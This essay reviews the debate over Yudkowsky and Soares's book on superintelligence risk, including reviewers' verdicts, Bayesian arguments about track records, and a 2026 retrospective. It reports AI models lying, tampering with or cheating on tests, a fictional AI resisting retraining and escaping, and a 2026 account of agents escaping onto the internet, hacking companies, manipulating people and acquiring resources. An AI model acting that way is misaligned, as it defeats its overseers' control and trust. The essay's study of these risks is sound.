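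Barnett and colleagues mainly criticize a passage in the supplement where the book's authors call language models "noisy sources of evidence". Companies have repeatedly trained the models to sound friendly, the passage argues, so an AI's claim to be friendly is very weak evidence that it is. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say this about anybody. In their example, a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could have many motives, including a plan to poison everyone, but nobody takes that idea seriously without specific evidence.

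A shop assistant on commission is a fairer comparison. If a company trains its staff to smile, the smile is weak evidence that the assistant likes the customer, but it isn't evidence of a plot. The authors are right that friendly words from a chatbot prove little. They have more trouble explaining how chatbots behave. Millions of people use them every day in situations that never came up in training, and hardly ever catch one plotting against humanity. S.K. replies that no present model could survive on its own or take over, so it would gain nothing by trying. That explanation is reasonable, but it also means that the theory made no prediction about how present models would behave in these situations.

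A theory that permits nearly any outcome can still look well supported if its defenders count the hits and excuse the misses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 50% chance of misbehaving in some stressful test if AIs have alien drives, and a 10% chance if AIs are easy to make nice. If the model misbehaves, the odds should shift towards alien drives by a factor of five. If it behaves, they should shift the other way by a factor of 1.8, so three models that behave would slightly outweigh one that doesn't.

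The authors say that AIs being mostly useful to most people is "not in tension" with their theory. This can't be quite right if cases of bad behaviour support it. As Yudkowsky explained in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, if one result would make you more confident of something, the opposite result must make you at least a little less confident. The authors also warn that lessons from language models may not carry over to a superintelligence at all. If they don't, the bad behaviour of Sydney and Grok loses its value as evidence, and so does the good behaviour of other AIs.

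Defenders of the book reply that MIRI's circle made many predictions that distinguished it from people who thought AI would never amount to much or would stay a passive tool, and that it did well on them. They say its view fails to make distinct predictions only against opponents who also expect powerful, goal-seeking AI but think it will turn out fine. Some add that these opponents' view is equally untestable, but that doesn't follow. If one side says AIs will keep getting easier to control as companies fix their faults, and the other says they might or might not, a run of uncontrollable models would be evidence against only the first.

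Barnett and colleagues do put forward a view that could fail in this way. They say companies made language models dramatically more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing them, noticing problems and patching them. They also explain why training should work better than the analogy with evolution suggests. Evolution can change only the genome, which contains nothing an animal learns in its lifetime, while training adjusts every weight in a network directly. They compare training to upbringing, arguing that children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably grow up to condemn it. S.K. objects that societies have condemned extramarital sex just as firmly but with less success.

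In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a different reason to question the word "alien". He argues that because AIs first learn from a vast amount of human writing, they need a grasp of concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early. Carlsmith also doubts that anyone needs to build an AI with long-term aims that would be safe to pursue without limit. He agrees with the book that even small flaws in such aims could be disastrous. But he thinks a system that follows instructions in safe ways can have many odd preferences and still be safe enough, so its makers have more room for error than the book allows.

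The authors could meet the complaint about testing by stating in advance what would count against their view, and their own writing contains some candidates. They write that people should judge an AI by how it behaves in strange, high-pressure situations, so good behaviour there should count against their view, especially if it improves as models become more capable. They also note that no amount of safety training has stopped "jailbreaks", inputs that get a model to break its rules. One participant in the Barnett discussion, who largely shares MIRI's view, said that a model nobody could jailbreak would change his mind, provided it didn't rely on separate filters. A third candidate would be closing the gap between what ChatGPT says about psychosis and what it does. If such gaps closed and stayed closed, an AI's knowledge of good behaviour would be a much better guide to its conduct than it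 is now.

The authors could fairly say that none of these would prove that a superintelligence is safe, but they would still need to become less sure.

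## How reviewers judged the account

In her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier complains that Yudkowsky and Soares never become less sure. Few other reviewers put it so strongly. Some thought the authors' past counted in their favour, and others thought it had little to do with whether the book was right.

### What the reviews brought up

In the New York Times, Stephen Marche compared the book to a Scientology manual, according to Wikipedia's article on the book. He also likened reading it to sharing a room with annoying students who were trying magic mushrooms for the first time. Neither comparison bears on whether anyone's forecasts came true. Scott Alexander found something useful in every review, friendly or hostile, except Marche's, which he called "remarkably bad". Among other things, Marche accuses the book of not defining "superintelligence", which it defines on page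 4.

Penguin quotes a kinder review from The Times, which said the authors "make a credible case for not being mad". The Guardian also recommended the book.

Of the seven reviewers discussed below who mention the authors' past, Scott Aaronson (2025) views their record most favourably. Aaronson, a computer scientist, read a draft and posted his thoughts before the book came out.

| Reviewer | Outlet | Date | What the review brings up | Effect on the verdict |
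|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | His own blog | 2025, before publication | Early warnings about powerful AI, deceitful AI and racing companies | In the authors' favour |
| The Guardian's reviewer | The Guardian | September 2025 | Nanotechnology by 2010 | Mildly against |
| Collier | Asterisk | September 2025 | The village idiot, neural networks, conclusions that never change | Against |
| Mowshowitz | His own newsletter | 2025 | Protein folding, and MIRI's part in the rise of DeepMind and OpenAI | Both ways |
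| Transformer's reviewer | Transformer | 2025 | Yudkowsky's influence on people who went on to found AI companies | Both ways |
| Kraus | Lawfare | 5 December 2025 | The "death with dignity" post | Background only |
| The Argument's reviewer | The Argument | 2025 | Yudkowsky's early career and influence | Background only |

Two of the seven reviewers use the authors' past to introduce them, then judge the book on its argument. The other five let that past affect their opinion, but they focus on different aspects of it. Aaronson, Collier and the Guardian's reviewer ask whether Yudkowsky was right. Transformer's reviewer is more interested in how his warnings affected the people who heard them, and Mowshowitz discusses both. Influence is poor evidence of accuracy, since people have built large movements on false prophecies.

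Mowshowitz and Collier also judge how the book tells the authors' story, and both find the telling inadequate.

### Collier's verdict

Collier calls both authors "persistently unable to update their priors", meaning that they fail to adjust their beliefs by the right amount when they see new evidence. Yudkowsky spent years teaching people online how to do this, so Collier credits "a young blogger named Eliezer Yudkowsky" with diagnosing the book's biggest weakness.

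She counts herself among the people who seriously worry about superintelligence, and she calls Yudkowsky "inarguably the founder of the field". But she objects that the book makes a worse case than its authors could.

She also writes that the thesis seems "selectively permeable to evidence". In her view, the authors include facts that support their argument but "retreat to the realm of pure reason" when the facts don't. For example, the best way to persuade a newcomer that extraordinarily advanced AI could exist is to point to the fairly advanced AI that already does. The authors do this, but in her reading they also hold that studying today's systems can't teach anyone how to control future ones.

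Chapter 5 annoys Collier most. In it, the authors write that a future full of flourishing people isn't the most efficient way to satisfy alien purposes, and that they could end the chapter there. They go on to answer five objections only because decades of experience have taught them that people find this "bitter pill" hard to swallow. Collier thinks some of the answers are good, but says that people had already made all of them by 2008. She calls the book "a regression" and advises newcomers to read Yudkowsky's old blog posts instead, because they will at least get the real argument there.

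"Unable to update" is too strong if she means it literally, since she credits Yudkowsky in the same review with admitting his mistake about neural networks. She evidently means that the main conclusion never changes, which is a fault only if the evidence should have changed it. Physicists' case against perpetual motion machines is the same as it was in 1900, and nobody faults them for that. But whether an AI would spare people is a somewhat different question now that AIs learn from human writing, and an answer written in 2008 could not have taken that into account.

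Her charge that the book uses evidence selectively is more serious, and readers can check it passage by passage. Her best example is still the book's one-sided treatment of Sydney.

### The replies

MIRI researcher Max Harms answered Collier the same month in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He had read Asterisk since it began and expected better of it.

Harms's two main objections were that the book's core argument doesn't need an intelligence explosion and that gradual progress wouldn't give humanity more than one try. Harms compared the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. People already know a lot about spacecraft, and all of it helps, but they get only one attempt at deflecting the asteroid. In Harms's view, Yudkowsky thinks present safety work is relevant but insufficient.

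On a smaller point, Harms rejected Collier's claim that the authors see nothing to learn from current systems. The book is full of examples from such systems, and it calls the researchers who study the insides of AIs "heroes". The correction is fair, because the supplement describes language models as evidence, though "noisy" evidence.

Harms also disputed Collier's claim that Yudkowsky's argument in 2006 was about an AI's values changing suddenly as it improved itself. Harms didn't remember this ever being the argument. Harms recalled that the problem was that nobody knew how to write the right values in by hand, or how to write a process that would arrive at them.

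Harms then relayed what Yudkowsky had said a few days earlier about his old thesis that an AI lacking just one human value could ruin the future. The book doesn't press this thesis, and Yudkowsky now thinks current technology is too crude to produce such a near miss. He expects an AI's goals to look roughly right in training and then turn out to be very different from what anyone hoped.

This is the best answer to Collier's main charge, because it shows Yudkowsky changing his argument in response to how people actually build AI. Including it in the book would have helped readers. The supplement still uses the older picture in places. This change of mind, like his earlier ones, made him more worried.

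Collier had also asked why the book spends so long on neural networks if the danger doesn't depend on them. Harms gave several reasons. General readers know systems like ChatGPT, and describing how engineers make them shows how little anyone understands of their inner workings. Harms added that the discussion "makes it clear that we know what we're talking about". Chapter 2 is therefore partly meant to show the authors' expertise, which makes it more relevant that one of them had misjudged the technology for years.

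Another MIRI employee, who had spent months researching chatbot flattery, objected to Collier's statement that chatbots flatter people for the easily understood reason that flattery keeps users engaged. The employee thought nobody knew this. A 2023 paper by Sharma and colleagues tested the leading hypothesis, which is that models learn to flatter because human raters reward flattery. Selecting answers that a model of human preferences scored highly increased only one of three kinds of flattery. Further training increased two of the three, and the model already flattered people considerably before that training began. The objection is good, but it applies equally to the supplement, which presents ChatGPT's flattery as what a theory of alien drives would predict.

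### What each side gave up

Collier replied in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*. She agreed that her review had been inaccurate in calling the intelligence explosion "load-bearing for everything that follows" in the book, and the sentence is no longer in the review. She stood by a narrower claim, that the book's story needs the first dangerous AI to be radically different from earlier ones.

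Collier said that Sable, the AI in the book's scenario, "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape. A defender of the book went through one of her summaries line by line and suspected that every sentence was false. The defender objected, for instance, that earlier versions of Sable had already thought about avoiding retraining, and that human engineers had built the private machine language in which it reasons. Collier accepted that she should have been more specific about the language, but pointed to page 123, where Sable's thoughts turn into something like a different language as it learns how to think. A third participant agreed that she had got the detail wrong, but thought that a corrected version would make the same point.

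The defender said the book's case against present safeguards rests on experience: AIs have got round people's precautions many times, so there is little reason to expect the next ones to hold. Collier replied that companies had fixed Sydney and MechaHitler, and that the remaining failures mostly came from bad incentives or lack of effort. She said one might conclude from the past that people have little to fear from the technical problem but will mess things up anyway, through laziness or the pursuit of power. Somebody else then brought up o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, which sometimes cheated flagrantly on their tasks. Their makers knew this before release and couldn't fix it in time. Each side chose different cases to judge the AI industry's track record, as usually happens in arguments about Yudkowsky's.

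Harms made the most important concession, agreeing that the book "fails to provide an argument that it's certain" everyone will die. Harms pointed out that the book's thesis can't just be about today's alignment techniques, because what matters is how good the techniques are when somebody builds a superintelligence. The authors think a wiser and better-informed civilisation could build one safely. Harms said it may be an easy call that a godlike AI with the wrong goals would squash people, but it is harder to predict the state of alignment science when that AI arrives.

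If the prediction that everyone dies depends on how far a young science will get by an unknown date, it depends on a hard call, which is a problem for the book's whole scheme of predictions. Some participants defended the authors' confidence. One said they were claiming only that the outcome is obvious "unless we were to learn new surprising information", and that many people wrongly believe recent chatbots have provided such information. Another called it a "medium call" that alignment research will lose the race with capabilities, which seems about right.

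### Credit for seeing it early

Aaronson thinks the authors' record should make "any empirically minded person" more inclined to believe them. In about 2008 he agreed with most computer scientists that Yudkowsky's worries were "comically premature". Since then, he writes, several things Yudkowsky warned of have happened. AI has reached human or superhuman ability at many things. AIs have lied to people in pursuit of a goal and tampered with the tests that score them. Companies have raced each other and dropped their safety commitments, each hoping to be, in Yudkowsky's phrase, "the first monkey to taste the poisoned banana".

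He doubts that an AI's goals are as independent of its intelligence as the authors say, and suspects that self-replicating nanotechnology would run into practical obstacles they haven't considered. But he thinks that even someone who agrees with a quarter of the book will want governments to be more cautious.

One of Aaronson's readers was sceptical of Yudkowsky because Yudkowsky had given about an 80% probability to Covid having leaked from a laboratory. Aaronson thought that was too high. His own estimate was 15%, down from above 50% before he followed a debate about the evidence. But he didn't see this as a reason to ignore Yudkowsky on AI, where he thought an honest person "would have to agree he was prescient". He compared listing Yudkowsky's errors about AI to nitpicking what Churchill got wrong about German rearmament in the 1930s.

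The Churchill comparison assumes the point in dispute. Churchill's mistakes look like details because people know how the war ended. Nobody can say yet which of Yudkowsky's errors are details, because nobody knows whether superintelligence will kill everyone.

Another reader asked what good the early warning had done. The reader thought a ten-year head start had produced nothing significant because most useful alignment work requires an AI to work on. Aaronson said he had asked Yudkowsky's followers much the same question in 2008 and still thought it was a good one. He added that Yudkowsky may have helped bring about what he was warning against, "in one of the greatest ironies of our lifetimes".

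How impressive Yudkowsky's record looks also depends on the comparison. He does very well against the Aaronson of 2008, but less well against Paul Christiano, who also expected powerful AI. A commenter on *reevaluating agi ruin in 2026* puts Christiano somewhat ahead on predictive accuracy, but says the gap "isn't huge" and mentions the lost Olympiad bet. The commenter also reports a recent conversation in which Christiano gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defines as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. If the report is accurate, the leading gradualist now thinks his own scenario is less likely than not, which is a large move toward Yudkowsky's view.

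### How much a track record should count

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a track record can change a reader's trust in the authors. Suppose a reader gives even odds that the authors are reliable guides to AI, then learns that one of their early warnings came true. If reliable guides would get such a warning right 60% of the time and unreliable ones 40%, the correct warning is 1.5 times as likely if the authors are reliable. The odds become 1.5 to 1, which is a 60% chance that they are reliable.

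Now the reader learns that the authors confidently predicted a date and got it wrong. Suppose reliable guides would make a mistake like that 20% of the time and unreliable ones 50%. The mistake is then 0.4 times as likely if the authors are reliable as if they are unreliable. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1.5 to 1 by 0.4 gives 0.6 to 1, or a 37.5% probability that the authors are reliable.

A reader who hears about both predictions therefore trusts the authors less than before, while one who hears only about the hit trusts them more, at 60%, even though neither has heard anything false. Critics can mislead readers in the same way by mentioning only the miss, which lowers trust to about 29%, less than the full record justifies.

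Readers who know that evidence has been selected can allow for it. The praise on Penguin's page misleads nobody, because everyone knows that publishers pick favourable quotations. Suppose reliable authors have a 60% chance of getting each prediction right, and unreliable authors have a 40% chance. If they make ten independent predictions, reliable authors will have at least one success to mention 99.99% of the time, and unreliable authors 99.4% of the time. Readers therefore learn almost nothing about the authors' reliability from hearing that at least one prediction came true, and much more from knowing how many predictions there were and how many failed.

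Real predictions are rarely independent, though. Yudkowsky's date of 2008 for the Singularity and his low opinion of neural networks both came partly from his belief that he understood how to design a mind. A critic who multiplies by 0.4 for each may be counting one fault twice.

It is much easier to judge a forecaster's record fairly when the forecaster wrote down a dated list of predictions in advance. Daniel Kokotajlo did so in 2021 with a year-by-year story called "What 2026 Looks Like". In Asterisk's *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, the interviewer goes through it with him. He predicted that AI hype would build through 2023 and that revenue would be high enough to pay for training runs costing over $100 million, and both happened. He also predicted American restrictions on selling chips to China, but he expected them in 2024 and they came in 2022. Readers can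 see from this roughly how good he is and what sort of mistakes he makes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer no such list in the book, and the distinction between easy and hard calls gives them a reason not to.

A good record in one field may also fail to carry over to another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of AI progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected progress to be too slow. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic, but their six-month predictions would have done pretty well if stretched to between six and 18 months.

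### Judging the reasons instead

The Argument's reviewer says the only question that matters about a book claiming everyone will die is whether the claim is correct. On this view, the authors' record is a distraction. A person who can follow a proof doesn't need to know how many earlier proofs its author got wrong, and Yudkowsky and Soares give their reasons at length.

A reader with the time and background should certainly start with the book's reasons, but they don't settle the question as a proof would. Collier, Harms and Aaronson are all well informed and take the danger seriously, yet none came away from the book as sure as Yudkowsky and Soares. Harms says that some people at MIRI, who presumably know the reasons as well as anyone, are more optimistic than Yudkowsky. He would "raise an eyebrow" at a reader whom the book brought to Yudkowsky's level of confidence.

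The book's reasons are not enough to settle the question, so a reader also has to rely on the authors' judgement, and it is reasonable to ask about that judgement first. A reader can also examine only the reasons that are on the page. Knowing how the authors have treated inconvenient facts before helps a reader guess whether they have left any out, and their own past is the easiest place to look.

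Events may persuade people more than arguments or track records do. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* describes how its writer found Yudkowsky's arguments intellectually convincing in 2022 without feeling that the danger was real, then drifted towards more moderate views and was "distinctly underwhelmed" by the book. The behaviour of AI agents in 2026 finally made the danger feel real.

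### One year later

In a post on 16 September 2026, a year after the book came out, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien set out to recap the year, consider how the book had aged and ask what to do next. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, ordinary programmers began "feeling the AI" in 2025, when agents became able to do software tasks that take hours. By March 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model could hack at the level of a national government, and in April the company announced a project to prevent the security crisis this might cause.

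In May, agents at OpenAI began to escape and got onto the internet. By July they were hacking other companies, and in a similar incident at Anthropic an AI manipulated people. OpenAI came "kinda-sorta clean" at the end of July, in the authors' words, and in August it emerged that the situation had been much worse than the first announcements implied. The post cites podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's description of several secret AI "civilizations" that arose and died out over the summer. Swarms of agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access, and systematically investigated their own mortality.

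These events fit the book well in some respects. Agents that take resources nobody offered them are a good example of the tenacity that, according to chapter 3, training should produce. The summer's news makes it hard to believe that AI will remain a passive tool.

But the same events also support part of Collier's case. In the book's story, Sable gets away with it the first time because nobody organises a response. In 2026 the agents that escaped were too weak to take over anything, people found out within months, and researchers could study what had gone wrong. Someone who expects gradual progress would have predicted roughly this, with dangerous behaviour appearing before the ability to take over. The authors' pessimism may still turn out to be justified if nobody uses the chance to learn.

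One of the book's descriptions of AI has also become more dated over the past year. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that OpenAI's o1 knew more than any single human but still seemed to them "shallow" beside a twelve-year-old. That was already a little dated in September 2025, two months after AI systems reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad. It looks very dated compared with the hacking and the swarms described in their anniversary post.

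Calling this a failed prediction would be unfair, because the remark was about one model from 2024 and the authors immediately added that the human advantage wouldn't last forever. But they also said it was getting harder to pin down what o1 lacked, and they gave neither a test for it nor a date by which an AI would have it. The world has changed since they wrote the passage, but readers can't tell from it whether the authors expected the change to come this fast.

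The book was also cautious about other people's expectations. It reported that company executives hoped to have the equivalent of a country full of geniuses in a datacentre soon, and advised taking anything executives say "with a grain of salt". By Todd's scoring, only a little scepticism was needed.
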